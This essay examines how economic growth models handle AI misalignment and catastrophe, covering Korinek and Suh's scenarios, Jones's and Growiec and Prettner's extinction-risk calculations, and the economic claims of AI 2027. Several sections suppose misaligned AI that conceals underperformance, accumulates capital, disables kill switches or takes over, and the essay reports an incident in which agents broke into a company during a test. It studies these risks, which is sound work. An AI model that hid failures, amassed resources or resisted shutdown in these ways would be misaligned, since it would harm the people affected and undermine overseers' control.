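Korinek and colleagues say that their scenarios leave out catastrophic risks, political economy, business cycles and financial market disruptions, and that any of these could be important in any scenario. They suggest that later versions may address some other omissions, such as differences in skill between workers, but they don't list catastrophic risks among these. They use *AI 2027*, a story about an AI takeover, as one benchmark for their extreme scenario, but they don't model the takeover.

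Korinek and Suh mention existential risk, such as human extinction, in one sentence of their introduction, citing work by Charles Jones. They also cite the mathematician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. But their automation index grows at a fixed rate, so AI never speeds up the automation of further tasks.

The slides for Korinek's Bank of England keynote mention alignment as work that humans may keep doing, but they don't present misalignment as a threat to the economy.

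### Machines without aims

In both models, firms get a task done by hiring people or renting capital, and AI is capital that can do more tasks. Only households and firms make decisions, so neither model can represent an AI system that has goals of its own, hides information or refuses an order.

In the 2026 model, a firm takes an automated task back from a machine only if capital becomes too expensive relative to labour. In the extreme scenario, AI does such a task for about 45 percent of what a person would cost, at the prices of an economy without AI. A firm that looked only at its own costs would therefore keep using an unreliable system until errors and checking added another 55 percent of what a person would cost. It would ignore damage to anyone else. If misaligned systems often caused such damage, the true gain per task would be smaller than the scenario assumes, and the GDP figures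 would overstate how much better off people were.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, consider an economy in which AI agents trade and coordinate with one another at a scale and speed that people can't directly oversee. They ask whether people will design this economy or it will emerge unplanned, and how separate it will be from the human one. They expect it to emerge unplanned on the current path. The scenario models, by contrast, would treat all of these trades as decisions by the agents' owners.

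An AI system might also want wealth. In *What remains scarce after AGI?*, Patel and the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discussed what would happen if some people or AIs valued accumulating wealth for its own sake. As a rough calculation, in Korinek and Suh's settings each unit of capital produces 0.5 units a year after full automation, while 0.1 units wear out. An owner who consumed nothing could therefore increase their capital by 40 percent a year, compared with 18 percent for the household in the model. An AI system that started with 1 percent of all capital and reinvested everything would own half of all capital after about 21 years.

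GDP growth would climb towards 40 percent a year, while people's own income still grew by 18 percent. GDP growth would then be a poor measure of how people were doing. An AI system can't legally own anything today, so it would have to act through people or companies unless the law changed.

### Everyone keeps what they own

Korinek and Suh's model has no market imperfections. In the 2026 model, wages and payments to capital owners add up to total output. Neither model includes theft, extortion or sabotage, or any spending to prevent them.

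Misaligned systems that did these things would first make the labour share hard to interpret. In the extreme scenario, labour receives 45 percent of income and owners of capital receive the other 55 percent, which a government can tax. If AI systems diverted part of the capital share, the labour share could stay at 45 percent even though much of the rest reached no human.

Even the collapsed wage depends on property rights. A worker in the AGI scenarios still earns as much as a unit of capital because employers compete for anything productive and the worker is free to accept the best offer. Restrepo's argument that workers could always withdraw to a zone without machines likewise assumes that the machines, or whoever directs them, would leave the zone alone. If nobody protects workers and their land, their income can fall below the wage in the model.

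### A timetable that nothing interrupts

Both models fix the path of AI's progress in advance, so an accident, a lawsuit or a moratorium can't alter it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, according to reports by OpenAI and the research group METR. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks.

Longer interruptions would affect wages as well as timing. If an accident in the second year of the aggressive AGI world led governments to halt automation for two years, wages would collapse about two years later than in the scenario, and people would have more time to build up capital. Wages could therefore stay higher for a while than under smooth progress. Leaving out accidents makes the scenarios too optimistic about output, but not necessarily about wages.

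Voters could also interrupt the timetable. Andy Hall of Stanford, in an essay excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), argues that people shut out of a boom may prevent it. He guesses that a real backlash will begin once unemployment rises by two percentage points and the public blames AI. Of the three 2026 scenarios, only the extreme one has unemployment rising that much by 2030, yet even there AI keeps spreading along the same curve.

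A backlash needn't stop AI altogether. Miranda Bogen, who founded an AI governance lab, told Transformer in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that she expects resistance to develop through several feedback loops. She said the quality of the remaining work and the exploitation of workers could lead governments to intervene.

### Welfare as consumption

Korinek and Suh ask what AGI would mean for output, wages and "ultimately human welfare". In their model, welfare is

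U = ∫ e^(−ρt)·u(C) dt,

where C is the household's consumption at time t, u is the satisfaction it gets from that consumption, and ρ is its impatience. The household lives forever and runs no risk of dying. It cares about neither freedom nor having a say in how society is run.

By this measure, a future in which people live comfortably at the discretion of an AI system is as good as one in which they are equally rich and in charge. Wages and growth are still meaningful in the first future, but they no longer show which scenario is better. For example, the household might no longer prefer full automation to a slower pace if faster automation also raised the chance of losing control of AI. Analyzing that trade-off requires the growth models with catastrophe in the next section.

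### The aggressive AGI world with unreliable machines

Suppose the machines in the aggressive AGI scenario, which can do every task after five years, usually follow instructions, but people can't easily tell when they don't.

People might respond to misaligned AI by checking its work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, summarises a model in which people's limited capacity to verify results, rather than a lack of intelligence, holds back growth.

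In Korinek and Suh's model, having people check AI's work would have the same effect as reserving jobs for them. If checking made up a fifth of all tasks, wages would eventually recover, but output per worker would level off at about 3.4 times its starting level instead of growing by 18 percent a year forever. Unreliable AI would therefore prevent most of the economy's growth but also prevent a permanent collapse in wages, as long as firms did the checking.

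Firms under competitive pressure might check the machines' work too little. Suppose the machines produce only a tenth of what they should on a tenth of all tasks, and conceal it. Because every task is essential, total output would be about 47 percent lower than in the scenario. If firms knew which tasks were failing, they would move machines to those tasks, and output would be only about 32 percent lower. The concealment would therefore reduce output by about 15 percent of the scenario's level.

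More serious disobedience would also affect the remedies for low wages. After year five, machines can police, audit and collect taxes. Unless the law reserves these tasks for people, a government would depend on the same machines to tax the owners of capital and pay the workers. The projections for the wage, the labour share and 18 percent growth all assume that someone can still enforce contracts.

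People couldn't easily switch the machines off either. Without any capital, output per worker in the model is 0.5, less than a quarter of its starting level. Shutting down AI alone would reduce output by less than this, because the model has only one kind of capital, so removing AI also removes every ordinary tool. But the longer an economy relies on AI, the more it would lose by shutting it down.

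### Who holds power when wages collapse?

Korinek and colleagues rightly list political economy separately from catastrophic risks. Most people could lose political power even if every AI system were perfectly obedient, because the systems would obey their owners.

Workers can keep bargaining power for a time after wages collapse, because the wage depends on what one more worker adds to output, while a general strike withdraws what all workers add together. In the aggressive scenario, wages collapse after about three years, but people still do some essential tasks until year five. If everyone stopped working during those two years, output would fall to zero, even though each worker earned no more than a unit of capital. Nearly everyone would have to join, since there would be more workers than the remaining human tasks required. After full automation, a general strike would reduce output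 by only 9 percent with 10 units of capital per worker, and by 1 percent with 100 units.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) examines what could replace workers' bargaining power. It describes a common worry that democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed workers. Industry brought workers together in cities and made it worthwhile to teach them to read, which also helped them organise strikes. If owners no longer need workers, promises to support them may not last.

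Trammell and Ho compare proposals by how much control over capital they give to citizens:

- **Universal basic income.** The government pays everyone cash. Citizens influence firms only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them.
- **Sovereign wealth funds.** The state owns shares and distributes the dividends. It can also govern firms as a shareholder, even if they move abroad.
- **Universal basic capital.** Citizens own the shares themselves and can vote as shareholders.
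- **Universal basic capital with kill switches.** Citizens can also physically shut down some equipment, much as strikers withdraw their labour. Trammell and Ho use this to illustrate the extreme end of the range, and warn that it could be very dangerous if done badly.

They also give a reason for optimism, which is that developed countries already make large transfers to people whose labour employers don't value much, including many old and disabled people. Rich taxpayers accept this partly because the legal system they fund punishes any one of them who cheats. This is evidence that transfers can last even when the recipients lack bargaining power at work. But most voters in these countries work, have worked or expect to grow old, so the same may not hold in an economy that needs hardly anyone's labour.

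All of these schemes except kill switches give citizens power over governments or firms, not directly over AI systems. A shareholder vote achieves little if managers can't control the company's AI. Even a kill switch works only as long as the AI can't disable it.

In *Economic Policy for AGI* (July 2026), Jacobs and Imas evaluate eleven policies for managing economic disruption from AI. Both work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies trying to build AGI. The DeepMind Institute, which published the essay, says that its pieces don't represent Google's official view.

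Jacobs and Imas assess agency and democratic empowerment separately from welfare and resilience, which isn't possible in a model that measures welfare only by consumption. They also assess how feasible each policy is and how well it would hold up across scenarios.

The distinction matters because a policy can protect people's incomes without giving them any say. A negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income falls below a set level, is one example. A Google DeepMind research paper also titled *Economic Policy for AGI* compares 24 measures for situations ranging from mild shocks to an economy without human labour, and recommends this tax as the central measure of its strategy. On Trammell and Ho's scale, the tax would rank near the weak end, next to universal basic income. It could replace lost wages but would do little to replace the power to strike.

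Hall doubts that AI companies can design the new arrangement. He thinks the people affected usually have to force social contracts on the powerful, so he advises the companies to measure AI's effects rather than plan redistribution. Hall expects voters to be strong, while Trammell and Ho worry that they will be weak, but both can be right at different times. In the extreme 2026 scenario, people still do about 70 percent of the economy's work without AI in 2030, so they could bring the economy to a halt. In the aggressive AGI world, they have less than five years to secure their position.

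### In defence of leaving it out

Every model leaves out most of the world, and one that included unemployment, investment, research, politics and AI takeover at once would have so many uncertain parameters that economists could learn little from it. Economists also have almost no data on how likely an AI catastrophe is or how much damage it would do, so including an estimate could make the results look more precise than they are.

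The result that full automation makes wages collapse is conditional on owners controlling the machines, so the possibility of misalignment also doesn't refute it. Leaving these problems out of the scenarios doesn't mean that economists consider them unimportant. In his 2024 paper, Korinek lists social and political stability and global AI governance among eight challenges that AI poses for economic policy.

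This defence works better for the modest scenario than for the extreme one. In the modest scenario, AI does 4 percent of the economy's work in 2030, and people take part in half of that. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent, nine-tenths of it without people. Capable AI that works with little supervision raises output, but it also gives a misaligned system more opportunity to do harm. Leaving misalignment out of the model is therefore less safe than leaving earthquakes out of a model of trade, since trade doesn't cause earthquakes. The scenario with the largest gains relies most on AI doing what its owners want, and users can't change that assumption with any of the model's seven inputs.

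## How have economists put catastrophe into growth models?

Several economists have built growth models that include catastrophe, so leaving it out of a scenario set is a choice. Charles Jones, for example, modelled the trade-off between growth and extinction risk almost three years before the 2026 scenarios he helped write.

### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, but that each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. He then works out how long people should keep using it.

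The answer depends on what a year of life is worth. US estimates put the value of a 40-year-old's life at about $10 million. With 40 years left to live, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption. Call this ratio v. One more year of AI raises consumption in all later years by a proportion g, but with probability q people lose those years altogether. Using AI is worthwhile as long as

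q·v ≤ g, or v ≤ g/q.

With g at 10 percent and q at 1 percent, people should keep using AI until v, the value of a year of life, has risen from 6 to 10. If q is 2 percent, the limit is 5. Because v is already 6, people shouldn't use AI at all in that case.

The ratio v rises as people get richer, because extra consumption adds less to their satisfaction while life matters to them as much as before. How fast it rises depends on η, which measures how much people dislike uneven consumption, as in Korinek and Suh's model, and here also how much they dislike risk. At η = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. At η = 2, satisfaction has a ceiling, and in Jones's calibration the average American already has six-sevenths of that maximum.

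| η | Growth in consumption before stopping | Years of AI use | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

Korinek and Suh set η at 2, so the middle row fits their model. Someone with the top row's value of η would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

Jones notes that people on low incomes would be more willing to accept the risk. At η = 2 and a risk of 2 percent a year, his formula implies that the average American would refuse to use AI, while anyone consuming less than 86 percent of the US average would want at least some of it. Most of the world's population consumes less than that, so people could disagree about AI even if they agreed on how dangerous it is.

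### Longer lives change the answer

In a second model, people decide once whether to adopt AI and face the whole risk at that moment. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
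| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At η = 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction. It would lift people from six-sevenths of the maximum satisfaction to all of it, a gain of one-seventh. Ordinary growth would eventually bring them there too, but that slower gain is worth half as much after discounting. AI therefore adds only a fourteenth of the maximum, or 7.1 percent. At η = 1, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing, and it is one reason to prefer the lower rows.

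Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and, at η = 2, raises the acceptable risk about sixfold. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so they can compensate for a chance of losing everything.

Caring more about the future strengthens both effects. If lifespans stay the same, hardly discounting the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because people have more to lose. But if people also live longer, it raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because all future generations would live longer too.

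The life-extension result depends on what medicine would achieve without dangerous AI. Jones assumes the death rate would otherwise stay at 1 percent forever. If slower research would halve it in fifty years, AI would only bring the benefit forward, and the acceptable risk would be lower. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that their view could lower the acceptable risk.

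### A scenario set that includes extinction

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, come closest to a scenario set with both growth and catastrophe in it. They study transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, a slightly higher bar than AGI. Their scenarios follow from four questions, each with a probability:

- Does transformative AI arrive (p₁)?
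- If so, does it take over the most important decisions, so that people can no longer interfere (p₂)?
- If it does, is it misaligned from the start (p₃)?
- If it isn't, does it later go wrong and resist correction (p₄)?

A takeover needn't be violent. Firms and governments might hand over decisions one by one because competitors who did so were faster. The probability of doom, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, is

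p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1−p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are one half, the probability of doom is 19 percent. The remaining outcomes are no transformative AI (50 percent), transformative AI under human control (25 percent) and *cornucopia*, in which a well-meaning AI runs a fast-growing economy for people's benefit (6 percent). Values of 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 give nearly the same probability of doom but a 70 percent chance of transformative AI under human control. Two people who agree on the risk of extinction can therefore expect very different economies.

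Growiec and Prettner also describe five ways in which an AI in charge could cause disaster:

- It doesn't care about people and uses all resources for something else.
- Its goal omits something people need, such as fresh water.
- Its goal includes something deadly, such as bacteria that are useful for making energy.
- Growth has side effects that slowly become lethal, and the AI doesn't respond to them.
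- It stops working after people have become dependent on it.

None of these requires the AI to be hostile. The second may also stay hidden for a long time if the AI must discover a new technology before it can separate what it values from what people need.

Growiec and Prettner calculate the extinction risk people should accept by comparing growth of 30 percent a year under AI rule with 1.75 percent without a takeover. In their main case, where η is 1.5 and people discount the future at 3 percent a year, people should accept an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28 percent. If extinction were certain but delayed, they should accept AI rule only if extinction were at least 196 years away.

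These limits are far stricter than Jones's, mostly because Growiec and Prettner assume life is already very good. They measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At η = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's six. The last column below repeats their calculation with Jones's value.

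| η | Acceptable immediate risk, Growiec and Prettner | The same with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

The 196 years would also shrink to about 63. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that transformative AI must be "almost" completely safe therefore doesn't hold if Jones's value is right. The acceptable risk would still be lower than some AI researchers' estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

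Another assumption has the opposite effect. Growiec and Prettner believe growth can explode only after a takeover, because human decisions would otherwise slow everything down. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, people remain in charge and still get 18 percent growth. The more growth people can have without giving up control, the less reason they have to risk a takeover. If AI under human control brought 5 percent growth, the 16 percent in the table would fall to 10 percent.

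### What is it worth paying to reduce the risk?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, again starts by valuing a life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effectively it reduces the risk. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile, even if future generations are given no weight.

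For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

The weak point is that nobody knows how much safety a given sum would buy. But spending 1 percent of GDP for twenty years would cost a fifth of one year's GDP, and by Jones's valuation it would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of extinction by only about 0.2 percentage points.

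Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, make a similar case for catastrophes in general. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on prevention, even without special concern for the distant future.

Growiec and Prettner find that people would give up much more. Even at η = 1, where people are relatively willing to gamble, they would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure would still be about 80 percent, so this result depends less on the assumed value of life than the 0.28 percent figure does. The sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds because consumption in the model grows by 30 percent a year. People would be back to today's level of consumption in about seven years and richer from then on.

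Growiec and Prettner overstate how much people would pay at the very low risk expected by Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher. They say it would be at least 10 percent of consumption, but their calculation uses a risk of about 2 percent after a takeover, while they put LeCun's overall estimate below 0.01 percent. At 0.01 percent, their formula gives about 0.2 percent of consumption.

### Waiting to learn more

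Jones's first two models treat the risk as known and unchanging. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) let society learn about the risk over time. If some of the harm is irreversible, it can be best to delay a technology that looks worthwhile today.

Suppose a technology has a 90 percent chance of being safe, in which case it would bring benefits worth 100 in total, 5 of them in the first year. Otherwise it does permanent damage worth 300. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60. If a year of small trials would show whether it is safe, waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 95 = 85.5. If people could undo the damage, they would lose little by starting at once.

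According to the published abstract of *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the best adoption path is gradual and usually speeds up as people learn. But when damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. In the example, if faster growth doubles both the total benefit and the damage but leaves the first year's benefit at 5, the advantage of waiting rises from 25.5 to 55.5. This is because the possible gains and losses are larger, while a year's delay sacrifices no more than before.

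Firms would adopt the technology too fast if they didn't bear all the damage it caused. Acemoglu and Lensman find that applying the same rule to every sector would help, but usually wouldn't be enough.

Their argument depends on people being able to discover the danger in time. It applies well to misuse or accidents that start small, and less well to an AI system that behaves during the trials and misbehaves later. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an online follow-up to Jones, also considers pauses. After a correction to its code in August 2025, it finds that pausing is optimal under some settings.

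### Do interest rates show what investors expect?

So far, the risk has been an assumption. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, look for investors' own expectations in *real interest rates*, which are interest rates after subtracting inflation. In a simplified form of the theory, the real rate is

r = ρ + η·g + q,

where ρ is impatience, g is expected growth in consumption and q is the yearly chance of extinction. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer, as in Korinek and Suh's model, or if they expect to be dead. Borrowers must offer savers more in both cases, so explosive growth and extinction should both raise rates. At η = 2, three extra points of expected growth would add six points to the rate, and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction would add one. A high rate therefore couldn't show whether investors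 welcomed AI or feared it.

When Chow and colleagues first presented the argument online, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, used the same reasoning when the 30-year real rate was 1.6 percent and the one-year rate was 1.2 percent. They called the one-year rate "utterly at odds" with AGI within 20 years, but by the theory above, a one-year rate mostly reflects what people expect over the next year.

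Long-term interest rates are better evidence. When they are low, they are strong evidence that investors aren't nearly certain of transformative AI, but only weak evidence against investors giving it a 10 percent chance. Suppose investors think there is a 10 percent chance that money will be worthless to them in 30 years, because they will be either dead or living in unlimited abundance. If nothing else changes, the annual interest rate on 30-year debt needs to be only 0.35 percentage points higher to compensate them. The increase is 1.2 points for a 30 percent chance and 2.3 points for a 50 percent chance.

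The newest evidence comes from Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, latest version July 2026), which examined US government bond yields around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, both before and after adjusting for inflation. For some maturities the average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points and lasted about six weeks. The drops clustered around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

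This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' theory predicts for good news about AI. If the theory is right, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.1 percentage points. If these changes were permanent and cumulative, the 30 releases would have cut expected growth by 1.5 percentage points a year. It's hard to believe that investors became that much more pessimistic about growth during three years of rapid AI progress, so the simple theory is probably missing something.

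Andrews and Farboodi discuss several reasons why yields on safe bonds can fall while investors become more optimistic about growth. AI may enrich wealthy people who save a lot and buy safe bonds. It may also shift wealth to owners of risky assets, so that the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to consume less even as the economy grows. Finally, faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, an explanation that Kung and Paron help to develop in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*.

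Other models predict a rise in interest rates for reasons unrelated to the original argument. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that those who are rich when transformative AI arrives will control more of it. So people compete for wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates reach 10 to 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition.

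Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Someone who expects a treatment for ageing in 2040, for example, may save more today to afford it, even though they also expect to be richer.

Some evidence supports the theory. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Chow and colleagues found that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher medium-term real rates, although earlier studies, many of them using shorter-term rates, had found a weak or even negative relationship. The event study also shows that AI news moves the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI. But until economists know which mechanism dominates, they can't infer from low or falling rates how likely investors think explosive growth or extinction is.

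### Where the probabilities come from

Jones calls his yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up". Growiec and Prettner call their four probabilities rough guesses. They chose these to match other researchers' overall estimates, but warn readers not to attribute the probabilities to those researchers. Both papers mainly calculate how much risk would be acceptable, which doesn't require knowing the actual risk. But deciding whether to go ahead requires comparing the acceptable risk with the actual risk.

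*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr, 2025), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, charts several paths for US GDP per head to 2050, including one where machines end scarcity and one where they cause human extinction. Wynne and Derr assign no probabilities to the paths, but they label these two as hypothetical and see little evidence for either. The case they consider more reasonable adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, which makes Americans a few thousand dollars richer by 2050.

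None of these models explains how AI would come to have the wrong aims. Growiec and Prettner review reasons to expect it, such as the difficulty of specifying what people want and the tendency of AI systems with almost any goal to seek resources. But these reasons don't enter the equations, where p₃ is the same however developers train or test their systems. In one version, the danger grows with consumption, but consumption is a poor stand-in for misalignment because an economy could get richer while its AI systems became easier to control.

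Jones's models don't distinguish misalignment from misuse. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones has two dangers in mind: someone might use AI to make a supervirus, or a superintelligent AI might wipe people out, perhaps without malice. Jones's equations represent both dangers with the same number, although tighter control over who can use AI would help against the first and do little about the second.

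Growth and risk are also separate inputs, so a user can combine 10 percent growth with any level of risk. Jones thinks they go together, because AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also most likely to be dangerous. If each extra point of growth added more risk than the last, people might do best with moderately capable AI, an option his comparison between using AI and shutting it down doesn't include.

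## Which economic claims in fast-takeover stories can these models test?

Economic models can test how fast a robot economy could grow, how many chips AI workers would need and how quickly people would change jobs. They can't settle whether AI research will speed itself up or whether an AI system will seize control. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known takeover story, makes claims about all of these. It describes month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and loses control of the resulting AI.

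*AI 2027* reads like fiction but is a forecast in the sense used here. Its timetable for 2027 is roughly its authors' median guess, and they think progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. The story has two endings, and unless stated otherwise, the claims below come from the one in which OpenBrain keeps racing.

| Date in the story | Claim |
|---|---|
| Late 2026 | The stock market has risen 30 percent in a year |
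| September 2027 | AI makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week |
| October 2027 | AI does 25 percent of the remote jobs that existed in 2024; unemployment has risen by one point in a year |
| End of 2028 | Factories build a million robots a month, and the robot economy could double in about a year without outside help |
| 2029 | Most people live on a luxurious basic income; the Dow Jones index passes one million |
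| Early 2030 | The robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean |

Korinek and colleagues cite *AI 2027* as a benchmark for their extreme scenario, but that scenario has growth of 15 percent by 2030, when the robot economy in *AI 2027* would be doubling at least once a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues, in turn, cite reviews of explosive growth by Epoch AI and the funder Open Philanthropy for their doubling times, and they largely agree with an account by Forethought.

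### How the early claims have held up

The claims about 2025 were fairly accurate. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected AI companies' revenue to triple that year and annual spending on data centres to reach $400 billion. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion to over $20 billion (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). The four largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in capital projects, though not all of that went to data centres (Mint, *Big Tech's spending spree is about far more than capex*, February 2026).

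The research timetable looks less secure. It rests partly on METR's measurements, in which the length of programming tasks that AI can complete had been doubling every four months since 2024. Kokotajlo and colleagues reasoned that if the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI could handle tasks that take people years. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, so the trend hasn't sped up much.

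METR's chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), gives a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March. It would take seven doublings to reach a 2,000-hour working year. At four months per doubling, AI would get there in mid-2028, more than a year later than in the story. The true starting point may be higher, because METR can't measure such long tasks reliably. But METR's figures are for a 50 percent success rate, and Kokotajlo and colleagues had 80 percent in mind.

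### Can a robot economy double every year?

In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, output grows at (A − ρ − δ)/η, or 18 percent a year, and so doubles in about 3.9 years. Doubling every year takes a growth rate of 69 percent, compounded continuously. With the other settings unchanged, A would have to be

2 × 0.693 + 0.04 + 0.1 = 1.53,

about three times the 0.5 that Korinek and Suh assume. A machine would then produce its own cost in under eight months instead of two years.

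Much of this gap depends on who does the saving. The households in Korinek and Suh's model consume nearly half of output, even at the higher growth rate. In *AI 2027*, an AI system plans the factories in special economic zones and uses most of their output to build more factories. If the system reinvested everything, growth would equal A − δ, and output would double every year with an A of about 0.8.

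The last row of the table uses the acceleration that Kokotajlo and colleagues say their story depicts, which is about one and a half orders of magnitude, starting from an economy that doubles every 20 years.

| Doubling time | A needed if households save | A needed if everything is reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 years | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 1 year | 1.53 | 0.79 |
| 7.6 months | 2.33 | 1.20 |

A threefold rise in output per unit of capital isn't absurd. A factory that now runs 80 hours a week could run for all 168 if it needed no workers, which would double its output. Even if the extra wear raised δ from 0.1 to 0.2, the A required in the first column would rise only from 1.53 to 1.63. A robot economy also needs no houses, which are a large part of today's capital stock. As shown earlier, an A of 1.0 fits today's income data just as well if machines can already do 86 percent of tasks. Output would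 then double in 1.6 years.

Better designs and cheaper robots could both bring about annual doubling, but they affect wages differently. If better designs raise A, people become more productive too, and the wage under full automation is 1.53, slightly above its starting level of 1.40. If robots become three times as productive for their cost, people become no more productive and the wage stays at 0.5. *AI 2027* fits the second case better, because its remaining human traders are reduced to work such as collecting old equipment for scrap.

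Kokotajlo and colleagues conclude from a car factory's output that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons, so it produces more than its own weight annually. They also cite insects and algae as signs that the minimum time could be weeks or even hours.

The factory's weight doesn't include its suppliers. If the mines, steelworks, parts makers and power stations behind those cars weigh three times as much as a million-ton factory, the factory and its suppliers together produce only about 0.4 times their own weight in cars each year. A ton of car is also much easier to make than a ton of chip-making equipment. The comparison shows that fast reproduction is physically conceivable for some machines, but not that a whole economy could reproduce that fast by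 2028.

Construction time is another obstacle. In Korinek and Suh's model, new capital produces from the day it is bought. If each factory took a year to build, a large share of the capital in an economy doubling every year would always be unfinished. Even if all output were reinvested, the required A would rise from 0.8 to 1.6. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that a million superintelligent managers would convert factories about five times as fast as in the past. Construction time therefore matters more to their result than the number of AI systems.

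Limited supplies of minerals and land would slow growth but probably wouldn't stop it within the story's time frame. In the version of Korinek and Suh's model with a fixed resource that earns 10 percent of income, a tenfold increase in capital lowers the return on capital by about a fifth. An economy that began by doubling every year would then take about 1.3 years to double. If the resource earned 30 percent of income, doubling would take 2.2 years. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect undersea mining robots and new ways of processing ore to postpone shortages.

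In the race ending of AI 2027, the AI system kills most people in 2030 because they are in the way of its factories and solar panels. The same scarcity of land makes landowners rich in Korinek and Suh's model, because there the AI has to pay for the land it uses.

### How soon would the whole economy notice?

A robot zone that doubles every year may still be too small to affect national output much. If it starts at 1 percent of the human economy's size, and the human economy grows by 2 percent a year, the two together grow by only 3 percent in the first year. The table shows how many years the robot economy takes to catch up.

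| Robot economy's starting size, relative to the human one | Doubling in 3.9 years | Doubling in 1 year | Doubling in 7.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| 5% | 19 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 15% | 12 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

The story's dates require both a fast doubling time and a large starting size. In the story, investors do put trillions of dollars into the zones. With $3 trillion of capital and an A of 1.5, the zones would produce about 15 percent of today's US output. Starting at the end of 2028, they would match that output in late 2031 if they doubled annually, or in autumn 2030 at the faster pace. By early 2030, though, the robot economy in the story has already outgrown its zones. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that trade with the human economy speeds up the early stages, but some of that faster growth is a transfer. When OpenBrain buys and converts a car factory, the robot economy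 grows at the car industry's expense.

Robots could replace workers sooner than they could double the economy. About 60 million Americans work outside the cognitive occupations. If a robot did the same work as a person but for 168 hours a week instead of 40, about 14 million robots could do all of these workers' jobs. At a million a month, factories would need 14 months to build them. If they started at the end of 2028, they would finish in early 2030. *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a similar date, with most of the economy automated by about 2029. But in the story armies get many of the robots, and others are closer to machine tools than to workers.

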